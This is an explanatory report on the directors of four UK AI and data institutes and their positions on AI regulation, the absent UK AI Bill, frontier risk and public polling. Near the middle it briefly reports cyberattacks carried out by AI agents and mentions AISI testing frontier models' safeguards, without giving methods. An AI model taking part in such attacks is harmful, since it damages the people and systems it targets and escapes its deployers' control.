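# Directors of UK civil-society AI and data institutes: tenures and positions on AI regulation and frontier risk

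## The institutes, their directors and the missing AI Bill

The Ada Lovelace Institute, the Open Data Institute (ODI), Connected by Data and the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) are independent British organisations that try to influence how governments, companies and public services use data and artificial intelligence. They have no legal powers. They publish research, advise officials and firms, and involve the public in decisions about technology. Connected by Data also campaigns.

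Britain has no general AI law, and the heads of these bodies differ on what one should contain. Ada argues for binding rules on everyone who builds, sells or uses AI. The ODI concentrates on data, Connected by Data on public participation and IFOW on rights at work. Their leaders also differ over frontier risk, meaning severe harm (large cyberattacks, help with weapons, loss of human control) from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

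### The four bodies

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on education, welfare and justice, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 with eight partners, including the Royal Society, the Alan Turing Institute and the technology industry's trade association, techUK. The foundation committed £5 million over five years, according to its *Carly Kind appointed Director of the Ada Lovelace Institute*, and is still the main funder. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and the philanthropic organisation Luminate have also contributed. Ada does research and public deliberation, and its *Our funders* says this mix of backers supports its independence from government, universities and the private sector. That seems broadly fair, though the research council distributes public money and techUK represents the companies that Ada wants the law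 to bind.

The ODI is older and began as a government project. The Chancellor announced it in the Autumn Statement of 2011, and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, founded it in 2012 with the computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt. According to the government press release *Open Data Institute appoints CEO* (2012), its first task was to demonstrate the commercial value of open data, which anyone may use and share. It is now a non-profit with a wider brief. It develops standards, builds tools and works with governments and businesses on what the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Open Data Institute* describes as trustworthy data infrastructure. It is the closest of the four institutes to a consultancy. It joined the alliance in September 2026.

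Jeni Tennison founded Connected by Data in 2022 to campaign on data governance, the rules and institutions that control who may collect, share and use data, and for what. She wanted people affected by a use of data to have a joint say in it. The organisation has four core staff, all part-time, and a turnover of about £400,000. It started with a fellowship from the Shuttleworth Foundation. Omidyar Network, Luminate, JRRT and the Mohn Westlake Foundation all supported it later but have since stopped.

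Connected by Data is also due to close in 2027. In *Why we're winding up in 2027*, Tennison (2026) says she gave it a maximum life of three to five years from the outset, because she expected the problem she had identified in 2021 to have changed by 2026. It changed sooner, when OpenAI released ChatGPT about six months after Connected by Data began work and the pressing arguments moved to the data behind generative AI and the technology's effects on creative and other workers. She says the fixed term made it easier to work with partners without competing for credit, but lost the organisation money at the end, when some funders turned down projects because it would not be there afterwards. Her board has asked her to look at whether another project could use the legal entity, an idea she says feels "a bit like cheating".

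IFOW's three co-founders are the former employment barrister Anna Thomas, the Nobel prize-winning economist Christopher Pissarides and the engineer Naomi Climer. It became a registered charity in November 2018. IFOW's *About us* describes it as a research and development institute, and the charity register also lists advocacy and advice among its activities. Its income grew about fourfold, from £228,830 in the year to August 2020 to £977,730 in the year to August 2024, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history INSTITUTE FOR THE FUTURE OF WORK*. Nearly all of the 2024 income came from donations and legacies. IFOW had eight employees that year, according to Open Charities' *INSTITUTE FOR THE FUTURE OF WORK*.

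### Who has led them

| Leader | Role | Start | End | Previous job | Next job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carly Kind | Ada, director | 15 July 2019 | February 2024 (on leave from 2023) | Independent consultant on technology and human rights | Privacy Commissioner of Australia |
| Francine Bennett | Ada, interim director | May 2023 | June 2024 | Vice-president of data at Healx, a biotech company | Ada board; British Library board from October 2025 |
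| Gaia Marcus | Ada, director | June 2024 | In post | Deputy director, Spatial Data Unit, Department for Levelling Up, Housing and Communities | – |
| Gavin Starks | ODI, chief executive | September 2012 (named) | 2016 | Founder of AMEE, an environmental data firm | Later founded Icebreaker One |
| Jeni Tennison | ODI, technical director | 2012 | 2016 | Independent consultant; technical architect of legislation.gov.uk | ODI chief executive |
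| Jeni Tennison | ODI, chief executive | 2016 | 2020 | ODI technical director | ODI vice-president |
| Jeni Tennison | ODI, vice-president | 2020 | About the end of 2021 | ODI chief executive | Connected by Data |
| Louise Burke | ODI, chief executive | After September 2021 | In post | ODI managing director | – |
| Nigel Shadbolt | ODI, co-founder and executive chair | 2012 (as co-director) | In post | Computer science professor | – |
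| Jeni Tennison | Connected by Data, founder and executive director | 2022 | In post; closure due in 2027 | ODI vice-president | – |
| Anna Thomas | IFOW, founding director; co-director since February 2024 | 2018 | In post | Barrister; head of policy, Future of Work Commission | – |
| Abby Gilbert | IFOW, co-director | February 2024 | In post | Academic and policy work | – |

Two people held the top job at the Ada Lovelace Institute at once, so its dates need the most care. Kind, a human rights lawyer and former legal director of the campaign group Privacy International, was the first director. The institute's *Francine Bennett to step in as Interim Director* (2023) announced that Bennett, a data scientist who had sat on Ada's board since 2019, would cover Kind's maternity leave from May to December 2023. Bennett went to the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety that November instead of Kind.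 Kind was still on leave when the Australian government chose her as Privacy Commissioner, as InnovationAus' *Govt appoints standalone privacy, FOI watchdogs* reported, and she never returned as Ada's director. Attorney-General Dreyfus's *Freedom of Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner appointments* gave 26 February 2024 as the start of her five-year term. Bennett's planned eight months of cover became about thirteen.

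The Ada Lovelace Institute (2024) announced Marcus's appointment on 2 April, with a start in June. She had spent much of her career in government, including as head of the National Data Strategy at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and as a deputy director at the Office for National Statistics. Before that she worked on data for charities, among them Parkinson's UK and the youth homelessness charity Centrepoint. There was no sign of a successor by early December 2026.

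The order of leadership at the ODI is clear, but the date Burke succeeded Tennison as chief executive is not. Starks ran the institute for about four years. The OECD's *Jeni Tennison* gives 2012, 2016 and 2020 as the years in which she became technical director, chief executive and vice-president. Burke, an accountant by training, joined in 2012 and served as chief finance officer and chief operating officer. An archived ODI team page shows that she was managing director in September 2021, when Tennison was still vice-president, so she became chief executive later. She therefore shouldn't be credited with everything the ODI published after Tennison stepped down as chief executive in 2020. Shadbolt has been there throughout and, as executive chair, is more involved in running the institute than an ordinary chair would be.

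IFOW has had joint leadership since February 2024, when it made Abby Gilbert co-director alongside Thomas (IFOW, 2024). Thomas was still in post in April 2026, when the Mayor of London named her deputy chair of a new taskforce on AI and jobs.

Three leaders of similar organisations are also relevant. Silkie Carlo became director of Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against state and corporate surveillance, in 2018. Jim Killock took over the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, in 2009. Gina Neff is executive director of the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, which is part of the University of Cambridge and so answers to the university rather than to its own board.

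### How the bodies connect

These people know one another, and two of their institutes share a funder. Tennison spent nine years in senior jobs at the ODI before she founded Connected by Data, so two of the four bodies reflect her ideas about data governance. Neff and Sana Khareghani, who once ran the government's Office for AI, are both trustees of IFOW. Luminate helped found Ada, has given it further funding and has also supported Connected by Data.

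The largest shared funder is the Nuffield Foundation. It created Ada and, according to its *£4.3 million for research to help shape the future of work*, gave £1.8 million for IFOW's Pissarides Review, a study of how automation affects work and wellbeing across the country. Imperial College London and Warwick Business School were partners in the review, and the final report came out in January 2025. The grant equals about two-thirds of IFOW's total income over the three years to August 2024, though partners may have received a share of it and some of the spending may fall outside those years. Because of this shared funding, agreement between Ada and IFOW is weaker evidence of a broad consensus than agreement between two bodies with separate backers would be, though none of this shows that Nuffield steers what either institute recommends.

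The leaders also have ties to government. Marcus came from the civil service. Tennison chairs the Responsible AI Advisory Panel of the Government Digital Service, the unit that builds and oversees digital public services, and Connected by Data has worked with the Department for Education on safety standards for generative AI in schools. Connected by Data's *Annual Report 2025–26* covers the panel and the schools work, as well as open letters criticising the government's approach to AI skills.

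### From white paper to missing bill

In March 2023 the Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper (a statement of policy that often comes before legislation). It proposed that existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and the Competition and Markets Authority for markets, use the powers they already had to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions. It did not propose a new regulator or a new AI law.

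This plan is attractive because a regulator who understands medicines or banking can judge AI in that field better than a general AI office could. But it leaves gaps, because each regulator can act only within its own remit, and a general-purpose model may end up in products across dozens of sectors or cause harm before any company has put it into a product.

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election was narrower and firmer, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that month's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government means to pass, the new government committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this wording "somewhat more tentative".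 The speech included neither a named bill nor a date, but people still came to speak of "the AI Bill" as though a text existed.

No such bill appeared in the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026. SCL's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) describes a Regulating for Growth bill with a regulatory sandbox, where businesses can test products, including AI products, in real-world conditions under controls. This makes testing easier but puts no duties on the developers of frontier models. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, carried over from the previous session, would impose new security duties on IT suppliers with trusted access to government, infrastructure and business networks. It comes closest to addressing frontier risk, since large cyberattacks are among the dangers, but it would protect the likely targets, and nothing in SCL's account would regulate the companies whose models might help an attacker.

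The government does have a body that examines those models, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed in February 2025. AISI's staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge useful for biological weapons, and try to break the companies' safeguards. They also publish research and advise ministers.

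AISI, however, is not a regulator and depends on companies agreeing to give it access. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or impose a fine, and a worrying test result creates no legal duty to act. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the planned legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding, but the May 2026 programme left them voluntary.

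### Whose view is it?

A director's signed article, speech, interview or quoted comment counts here as that person's view. A report, policy briefing or consultation response counts as the institute's view, even if the director wrote the foreword. For example, Tennison's essay on closing Connected by Data counts as her view, and the body of its annual report counts as the organisation's. The two views are unlikely to differ much in a team of four part-timers, but they can at Ada, where research staff contribute to the reports and the directors change.

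Bennett was in charge of Ada in the summer and autumn of 2023, although Kind kept the title of director until February 2024. Ada's publications from those months should not be attributed to either woman as a personal opinion. Since February 2024, Kind has spoken as an Australian regulator. At IFOW, Thomas's remarks after that month are the views of one of two co-directors.

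## Ada: binding rules for everyone who builds, sells or uses AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants Parliament to place legal duties on both the companies that develop AI and the organisations that use it, and to give regulators enough power and money to enforce them. It has held this view under Kind, Bennett and Marcus. Under Marcus it has asked for a wider law and criticised ministers more bluntly for failing to produce one.

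The Ada Lovelace Institute makes the argument most fully in *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023 while Bennett was interim director. It makes 18 recommendations in response to that year's white paper. Some of the argument goes back to *Regulate to innovate*, which Ada published in 2021 under Kind. There, Ada called for general rules with statutory force, which existing regulators would apply in their own fields with help from central teams. The white paper included general principles and central support but did not give the principles statutory force.

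### Where the regulators fall short

Ada thought it plausible that strong regulators, such as those for finance and medicines, would build the white paper's principles into their work, but it objected that much of the economy has no such regulator. No regulator oversees recruitment and employment as a whole. An uneven set of bodies covers schools and policing, and government departments that use AI to look for benefit or tax fraud often face no direct regulation. In these areas people rely on data protection and equality law, which the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission enforce across the whole economy. Ada argued that neither has the resources to do this properly.

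Ada commissioned the law firm AWO to test this on three imaginary cases. In one, an AI system manages shifts at a workplace. In another, a lender uses AI to analyse an applicant's biometric data (measurements of the body, such as the face or voice) before granting a mortgage. The last is a government chatbot that advises benefit claimants and runs on a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data on which companies can build many products. AWO's lawyers rated the protection that each person would have:

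| | Shift management | Mortgage assessment | Benefits chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirements to consider in advance | Limited | Medium | Low |
| Chance that a regulator prevents the harm | Unlikely | Medium | Very unlikely |
| Person's ability to discover and prove the harm | Low to medium | Poor | Poor |
| Legal right to redress | Medium | Good | Medium |
| Practical to use that right | No | Yes | Yes |

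The mortgage applicant is best protected, because finance has a powerful regulator and a free ombudsman, but would still struggle to discover that anything had gone wrong. The worker has some rights but would have to go to a court or an employment tribunal to enforce them. AWO assumed that the data protection bill then before Parliament would pass, but it never became law, so the ratings are a guide to where the gaps lay and don't describe the law today.

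To close these gaps, Ada proposed giving regulators a legal duty to apply the principles and having them report their progress to Parliament. Regulators would have a common set of powers, including the power to demand information and to set safety requirements for developers before a product reaches the market. Ada also wanted foundation model companies to report to the authorities if they operate in Britain or sell to British organisations. It proposed piloting an AI ombudsman, who would help people with complaints where no free scheme exists, send them to the right regulator if necessary and tell ministers what kinds of harm were emerging.

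The Ada Lovelace Institute said AI regulation would need funding similar to that of the civil nuclear, aviation and medicines regulators, which receive tens of millions of pounds or more a year. This is the weakest part of its case. A nuclear regulator oversees a small number of known sites, whereas AI is used in almost every office. The comparison gives a rough sense of scale but doesn't show what the money would pay for.

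### From "explore" to "hard rules"

Several of the 2023 recommendations begin with "explore" or "review". Ada was trying to improve a framework ministers had already chosen, though it did ask for parliamentary time for a law on foundation models. It was still fairly friendly towards the government in February 2024, near the end of Bennett's time in charge. Michael Birtwistle, its associate director for law and policy, credited the government with strengthening its "initially light-touch approach" in response to general-purpose AI (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024).

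Marcus was more demanding from the start. Responding to the King's Speech in July 2024, a month or so into the job, she said that voluntary commitments from the industry were not good enough and that "only hard rules enshrined in law" could make developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use) comply. She welcomed Labour's plan to regulate the most powerful models but called it a first step. The comprehensive law she described (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) would also cover live facial recognition by the police, AI in public services and AI at work. It would put the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, on a statutory footing.

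Most of this was in the 2023 report in some form. One change since then was political. Labour had promised binding rules, so Ada could reasonably ask for more of them. Marcus has also put more emphasis on the power of the big technology companies. She said in a June 2025 interview with the New Statesman, *The deployment of AI often outpaces our ability to govern it effectively*, that Britain relied too heavily on a few firms that were "largely marking their own homework". The 2023 report covered market concentration in part of a text box, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025-28*, which opens with a signed note from Marcus, lists redistributing power as one of four objectives.

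Ada thought ministers could have a draft bill by April or May 2026 if they began a consultation in late October 2025, according to *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026* (Hersey, 2025). Neither the consultation nor the bill had appeared by then. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, had already ruled out a "big all-encompassing bill" in December 2025, preferring to identify specific areas that needed rules.

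At a meeting in the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, Marcus warned that this wait-and-see approach "inevitably becomes whack-a-mole", according to *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* (Holmes, 2026). Chris Holmes, a peer with his own AI bill, hosted the event. By his count, the government had accepted that it needed new primary legislation on at least four subjects: frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the AI Growth Lab, its planned scheme for testing products. Each law would have to compete for time in Parliament, and none would cover the next product to cause trouble. But a short law about chatbots is easier to write well than a general one, and ministers could pass it sooner.

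### Who should carry which risk

Ada bases these positions on a principle in its strategy. The AI value chain is the sequence of firms and bodies that supply data, build models, turn them into products and use them. Ada thinks that whoever can best manage a risk at each point in the chain should have both a credible incentive and the power to manage it. In practice, the incentive and the power often belong to different organisations.

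Suppose a hospital buys software that drafts discharge letters from doctors' notes. A small British firm sells the software, which it built on an American company's foundation model. The American company then updates the model, and the letters start to leave out some patients' allergies.

The hospital has a strong incentive to prevent this, because its patients will suffer and may sue. It can make staff check the letters, compare a sample with the original notes and stop using the software. But it can't inspect the model and may not even know that anyone has changed it. The British firm can rerun its tests after an update if it hears about it. Only the American company knows what it altered and can warn its customers in advance or hold the update back. It is also the furthest from the patient, and it has little to lose if its contract passes liability down the chain.

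Under a law based on Ada's principle, AI suppliers would have to give their customers more information and take on some of their liability. The American company would have to test and disclose updates, and would be liable if it didn't. The British firm would have to show that its product was safe for discharge letters. The hospital would still be responsible for how its staff used the product. A regulator would need the power to trace the fault back to the model, since one that can examine only the hospital will tend to blame the hospital.

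Birtwistle told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that, outside safety fields such as medicine, very few rules apply to developing, fine-tuning, hosting, selling or buying AI (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025, uncorrected transcript). Kevin Fong, a consultant anaesthetist, told the same hearing that medicine's usual way of assigning responsibility may not work for AI. Heart-tracing machines have suggested diagnoses since he qualified in 1998, and the doctor remains responsible because doctors learn how the technology works and where it fails. He did not know how to divide responsibility when nobody can explain how an algorithm reached its answer.

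There is also an economic argument for binding rules. Ada said in 2023 that large suppliers can use contracts to push legal and financial risk onto smaller firms and users at the end of the supply chain. Britain is stronger in AI products and services than in building the underlying models, so British businesses would carry much of that risk. This seems to me the institute's best reply to the charge that regulation harms growth, though Ada uses it surprisingly little.

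However, the principle is hard to apply when more than one company could have prevented the harm. In the hospital case, either a warning from the American company or a new test by the British firm would have caught the fault. Ada acknowledged in 2023 that deciding who is most able to act is a challenge. Parliament could set separate duties for each company, or leave judges to decide the question after patients have been harmed. An AI model company might also respond to new liability by refusing to supply hospitals.

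The idea has gained support in Parliament. The MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, and that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that their 20 recommendations include due diligence duties for developers.

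Birtwistle applied the same reasoning to the summer's cyberattacks by AI agents. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents' developers and deployers were "the only actors that could have changed the outcome". This case was easier than the hospital's because OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agents.

### What the 72% figure shows

Marcus and her colleagues often cite a survey in which 72% of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. Ada commissioned it with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The research organisation NatCen ran it in November 2024 on a panel recruited by random sampling, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*. The sample was 3,513 UK adults. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and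 regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) compares the result with 62% in the previous wave, for which the two institutes surveyed more than 4,000 adults in November 2022.

The ten-point rise looks real. Sampling error on the difference between two surveys of this size is about two percentage points, or slightly more after weighting. Modhvadia notes in *How do people feel about AI?* that the first wave covered Great Britain and the second the whole United Kingdom. Northern Ireland has only about 3% of the UK population, so adding it can't account for the rise. NatCen also found that support held up across political orientations.

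What people were supporting is less clear. Respondents were asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, and they could choose more than one answer. In the first wave, 59% chose a clear procedure for appealing to a human and 54% chose clear explanations of how AI works, so laws were only slightly ahead. Respondents didn't have to say which law they wanted or what they would give up for it. Someone who picked "laws and regulations" might have wanted a general AI act, a rule about deepfakes or better enforcement of data protection law. The figure is good evidence that ministers would not face a public backlash if they regulated AI, but poor evidence of support for any particular bill.

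Poll results on AI regulation depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that favours light regulation, found that 56% of UK respondents wanted policymakers to move cautiously before making new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. But in the same survey, 70% wanted to hold AI companies legally accountable for bad outcomes.

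Ada tried to address trade-offs in a further poll of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% agreed that companies should not roll out AI products until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". Imogen Parker, an associate director at Ada, takes this as a clear public preference for safety over speed. People tend to agree with statements in surveys, and few would defend unsafe products. But only 38% agreed that keeping up with other countries was important even if it meant lighter rules, which suggests that respondents weren't simply agreeing with everything.

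Parker writes that 89% of people in the same poll thought it important that AI is regulated independently. Holmes cites this as 89% support for an independent regulator, which is a stronger claim. His bill would create a new AI Authority, but existing regulators such as Ofcom are also independent. In the first wave of the older survey, 41% chose an independent regulator as the body that should be responsible for ensuring that AI is used safely, making it the most popular choice.

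### Growth, access and trust

Ministers' case against a general law has shifted. In early 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said Britain would "test and understand" AI before regulating it and would offer businesses stability in the meantime. The worry was that broad rules written too early would slow investment and discourage organisations from using AI. Under his successor, Andy Burnham, a government spokesperson conceded that the existing framework might not always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government now wants an international agreement first and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get one. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, added that restrictions imposed by Britain alone could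 limit its access to advanced models, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026).

Ada replies that adoption depends on trust, which depends on regulation. Parker argues that AI will come into widespread use faster if it is made "safe before sale". Nuala Polo, Ada's UK public policy lead, says in TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* that the government is "betting big on AI, but success requires public trust".

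There is only weak evidence that distrust stops individuals from using AI. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* reports that 48% of the public would rather avoid AI, but 43% expect to use it in future, compared with 26% who don't. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, based on a 2025 survey of 3,727 adults, describes people who have had good experiences with AI but still worry about its effects on society. In public services, people may have no choice about using AI, as Marcus herself has pointed out, so a hospital can adopt a tool whatever its patients think of it.

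Ada has a stronger case about organisations. Parker cites a study by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank separate from Ada's main funder, in which a large majority of GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to using AI. She says many police forces have held back from newer biometric technology because they lacked confidence without a proper legal framework, and major insurers are trying to exclude AI risks from company policies. GPs, police forces and insurers could end up in court or paying a claim, and they want to know the rules. But that is an argument about legal certainty, and it would hold even if the public trusted AI completely.

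Trust can also grow without a new law. In research by the innovation charity Nesta that TechRound describes, support for an AI system rose as people learned how it worked and how it was reviewed. None of these studies compares adoption before and after a country passed an AI law, which is the comparison needed to test Ada's claim. Ada raised a similar problem in *Measuring Up*, published in May 2026, which criticises policymakers for paying too little attention to whether AI governance works, according to *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026).

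Appealing to trust does not address Reynolds's concern that American companies might keep their best models out of Britain. Europe's experience is more relevant. Birtwistle told the committee in 2025 that almost all the major AI companies had signed up to the EU's special rules for the most powerful general-purpose systems. But the EU is a much bigger market than Britain, so companies have more reason to accept its demands.

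The government has also weakened its own argument. In October 2026 it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). If foreign companies would withdraw their models to escape British regulation, they might also do so to escape this clause, which would not help a patient or job applicant seeking redress.

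## ODI, Connected by Data and the Institute for the Future of Work: data, public participation and workplace rights

### The ODI: begin with the data

The ODI argues that policy should begin with data, because AI is only as good as the data it is built on, whereas Ada starts with legal duties. In *No data, no AI*, Simperl recalls launching the institute's data-centric AI programme when discussion focused so heavily on models and computing power that data risked becoming an afterthought. The position comes from institutional papers, not from Burke or Shadbolt personally.

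The case rests on the gap between how a model performs in tests and in use. According to the Open Data Institute's *Data-centric AI*, published in late 2023, many AI datasets are small, artificially generated or unrepresentative of the country or company where the model will be used, so the model does well on the available data and worse on real problems. For example, a model that reads eye scans might miss disease in groups of patients whose scans were absent from its training data, and no rule about the model's design would supply the missing scans.

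The ODI has been less definite about which of its proposals need a law. In the same paper it said that better data practices should be "adopted and mandated across industry", but most of its detailed proposals, including shared standards, clearer licences, practical toolkits and training for engineers, do not require legislation. The main exception was its call for mandatory access to data for work on problems such as climate change and infectious disease. It proposed only to explore whether AI companies should have to disclose where their data came from.

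The Open Data Institute (ODI) had taken a firmer position by late 2024. After an event that October, it said the AI Bill should give data as much prominence as models and require clear reporting on the different types of data behind AI. It also wanted more disclosure of training data, especially for high-risk models. MadTech's *Fundamental issues* (2024) had reported in July that an ODI white paper made five requests of the new government. According to IoT Insider, one was to enforce data protection and labour rights in the data supply chain, which regulators could do largely under existing law.

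The voluntary part has limits. At the October event, Omar Benjelloun of Google presented Croissant, a common format for describing datasets in a way software can read. Some attendees objected to the cost of using it at scale. The ODI also planned an index to measure how open AI developers are about their data, but a company that wants to withhold that information can accept a low score.

With no AI Bill, the ODI's agenda has advanced mainly through public spending. The government is building a National Data Library to make public-sector data easier to use, with funding of over £100 million according to its *National Data Library* (2026). The OECD lists the ODI among more than 200 organisations and experts that the government consulted. In *Can the AI Opportunities Action Plan deliver*, the ODI asked for formal standards on data quality and provenance (where data comes from) and a published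 roadmap for the country's data infrastructure. Its more recent strategy review, *State of the Data Nation*, keeps this focus.

AI has also complicated the cause of open data, which Shadbolt helped found the Open Data Institute to promote. In 2026 the institute advertised a webinar with him on scraping, the bulk copying of web content, and on whether the case for open data still holds when others can exploit that openness. The 2023 paper had warned that people might stop contributing to open datasets.

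Better data can't settle whether anyone should use a system at all. An employer could hold perfect records on its staff and still use them to set unreasonable targets. The ODI replies that "data-centric" covers the practices and communities around data as well as the data. It points to the INSIGHT hub, a store of eye scans for training AI, where a participatory panel decides on access. Such a panel works best where a separate body controls the data, but an employer already holds its staff records and doesn't have to ask anyone for them.

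The Open Data Institute (ODI) has a commercial interest in its recommendations, because organisations that follow them might well hire it to help. On its *News* page, it advertises training and consultancy and announces a partnership with the software company SAP on "AI-ready" data infrastructure. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for AI policy, helped fund the data-centric AI programme. The ODI is a non-profit, so no shareholder gains, but it still needs clients and grants. There is no sign that the money dictated its recommendations, and some technology companies would dislike compulsory reporting. Any effect is probably on emphasis, since the ODI writes far more about standards and toolkits than about penalties.

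### Connected by Data: a say for the people affected

Tennison's main concern is who decides how a technology is used. In *Let's give people power over AI*, Tennison and Tim Davies, Connected by Data's research and practice director, argue that the people a technology affects, not the companies selling it, have the moral authority to make ethical decisions about its use.

Individual consent lets each person agree or refuse to share their own data, but it gives little protection when a system draws conclusions about groups. A resident who refuses to share data with the police can't keep patrols off the street if the police can predict crime from the neighbours' records. Tennison and Davies suggest that predictive policing may be acceptable when it sends patrols to streets with many burglaries, but not when it leads to more stop and search in neighbourhoods with large ethnic minority communities.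 Because these consequences are collective, no resident can make that choice alone. They also argue that not everyone can learn enough to judge every system independently, whereas a group can learn and decide together.

Connected by Data tried this out during the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Its *People's Panel on AI* (2023) announced 12 members, and KCESP, a Cambridge research centre that supported the project, also gives 12. But Tennison and Davies count 11, and Davies (2023) thanks 11 people by name in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*. The Sortition Foundation chose the members by lottery to reflect differences in age, gender, ethnicity, region, deprivation and familiarity with AI. A group this small can't represent a country statistically, and Davies says the members came from across England, not the whole UK.

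Over four days, the panel attended sessions of the AI Fringe, a programme of public events around the summit, questioned experts, tried AI tools and watched the summit's livestream. The members spent the last morning writing recommendations and then presented them to people from government, industry, universities and charities. Tennison and Davies say that members mainly felt fear at the start, but became more hopeful as they discovered the tools' limits. ChatGPT, for instance, couldn't answer questions about that day's weather. This kind of reassurance is now out of date, since chatbots can look up the weather and do much more.

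The panel made seven recommendations:

1. a global governing body for AI that includes citizens and the Global South;
2. a British system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions;
3. public education about AI's risks and opportunities;
4. training and support for workers, perhaps from a fund to which employers contribute;
5. a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being;
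6. inclusive collaboration on how AI should serve human needs;
7. transparency, for example through a "black box" recorder that protects companies' intellectual property but allows others to examine what happened when something goes wrong.

Most of these concern who should decide, and few specify what a regulator should require of companies. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of techUK, praised the panel for insisting on public involvement but made no commitment in his published remarks. Connected by Data traces two later projects to the panel, though neither changed a rule. One is a public advisory group for the Public Voices in AI research programme, and the other is Let's Talk AI, a national AI literacy campaign that began in April 2026.

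Its work with schools had a clearer effect. In autumn 2025 more than 1,000 students in 23 schools and other settings discussed generative AI, using materials that let their teachers run the workshops. Fay Skevington of the Department for Education said the students' views "directly informed" the national safety standards it published in January 2026. Although the department had paid for part of the project, her statement is better evidence of the project's influence than the organisers' own claims.

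Connected by Data has also tried to build a field that can outlast it. It started the Data and AI Civil Society Network, whose more than 140 members share information, organise joint letters and have formed smaller groups on welfare technology and digital identity. Kate Jones, who had to learn AI policy from scratch at the union UNISON, called the network vital in her first years there. Connected by Data says such a network needs active maintenance, but it can provide only light administrative support, and someone else will have to maintain the network after 2027.

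In February 2026 Connected by Data co-organised the second Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, online and in New Delhi, alongside the India AI Impact Summit. The programme drew on more than 90 studies and projects, and over 250 people took part in the symposium and an official pre-summit event. Connected by Data used the occasion to argue that democratic AI should mean "citizen voice, choice and control", not just wider access to the technology.

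The obvious problem with small panels is scale, because they can't keep up with the few companies that supply AI to the whole world. Tennison and Davies accept that scaling is hard, but reply that most of the decisions that matter to people are local, such as which data a hospital collects or whether a chatbot replaces proper mental health support. Existing unions, school governors and patient groups could take these on. This argument is persuasive about how organisations use AI but less so about how companies design the underlying models, and the panel itself put a global body first on its list.

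Local groups may also reject AI. Connected by Data reported in 2026 that a significant share of people object to AI strongly enough to avoid it, and warned against treating them as slow adopters. A "powerful say" would have to include the power to refuse AI, which ministers and companies are unlikely to offer without pressure.

### IFOW: duties on employers

Thomas wants employers to examine software before it affects anyone's job. The Institute for the Future of Work's *An Accountability for Algorithms Act* (2020) proposed a law requiring organisations that develop or use algorithms to assess the algorithms' effects on equality in advance and make reasonable adjustments to eliminate unlawful discrimination. The duty would apply above a threshold of risk and extend to other important firms in the supply chain.

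Employers would have to report when they use algorithms to help make decisions about staff, why they do so and with what results. Workers would have a right to know about the human decisions behind a system as well as its technical design, and to have reasonable involvement in developing and applying it. Unions and other groups could make an employer explain how its use of data affects equality. A new forum would coordinate existing regulators, who could demand full assessments and suspend an algorithm while they investigated.

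The union Prospect (2020), which had contributed to the research, backed the proposal. A month after the main report came out, Thomas criticised the government's data ethics advisers for recommending further guidance instead of new legislation. She acknowledged in a blog post for the Institute for the Future of Work that she had advised on their review. In April 2024, when the TUC published a draft AI bill for the workplace, she still said regulation was "urgently needed to protect workers".

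The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) draws much of the evidence for its current position from its Pissarides Review, which studied regions, firms and individual workers. The researchers built an index of technological disruption, analysed the skills in job adverts, surveyed firms and workers, and added case studies. *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing* (2025) reports that almost 80% of the firms surveyed had adopted AI, robots or automated equipment for physical tasks in the three years to 2023, and a similar share had done so for mental tasks. These categories are too broad to show how many firms used AI.

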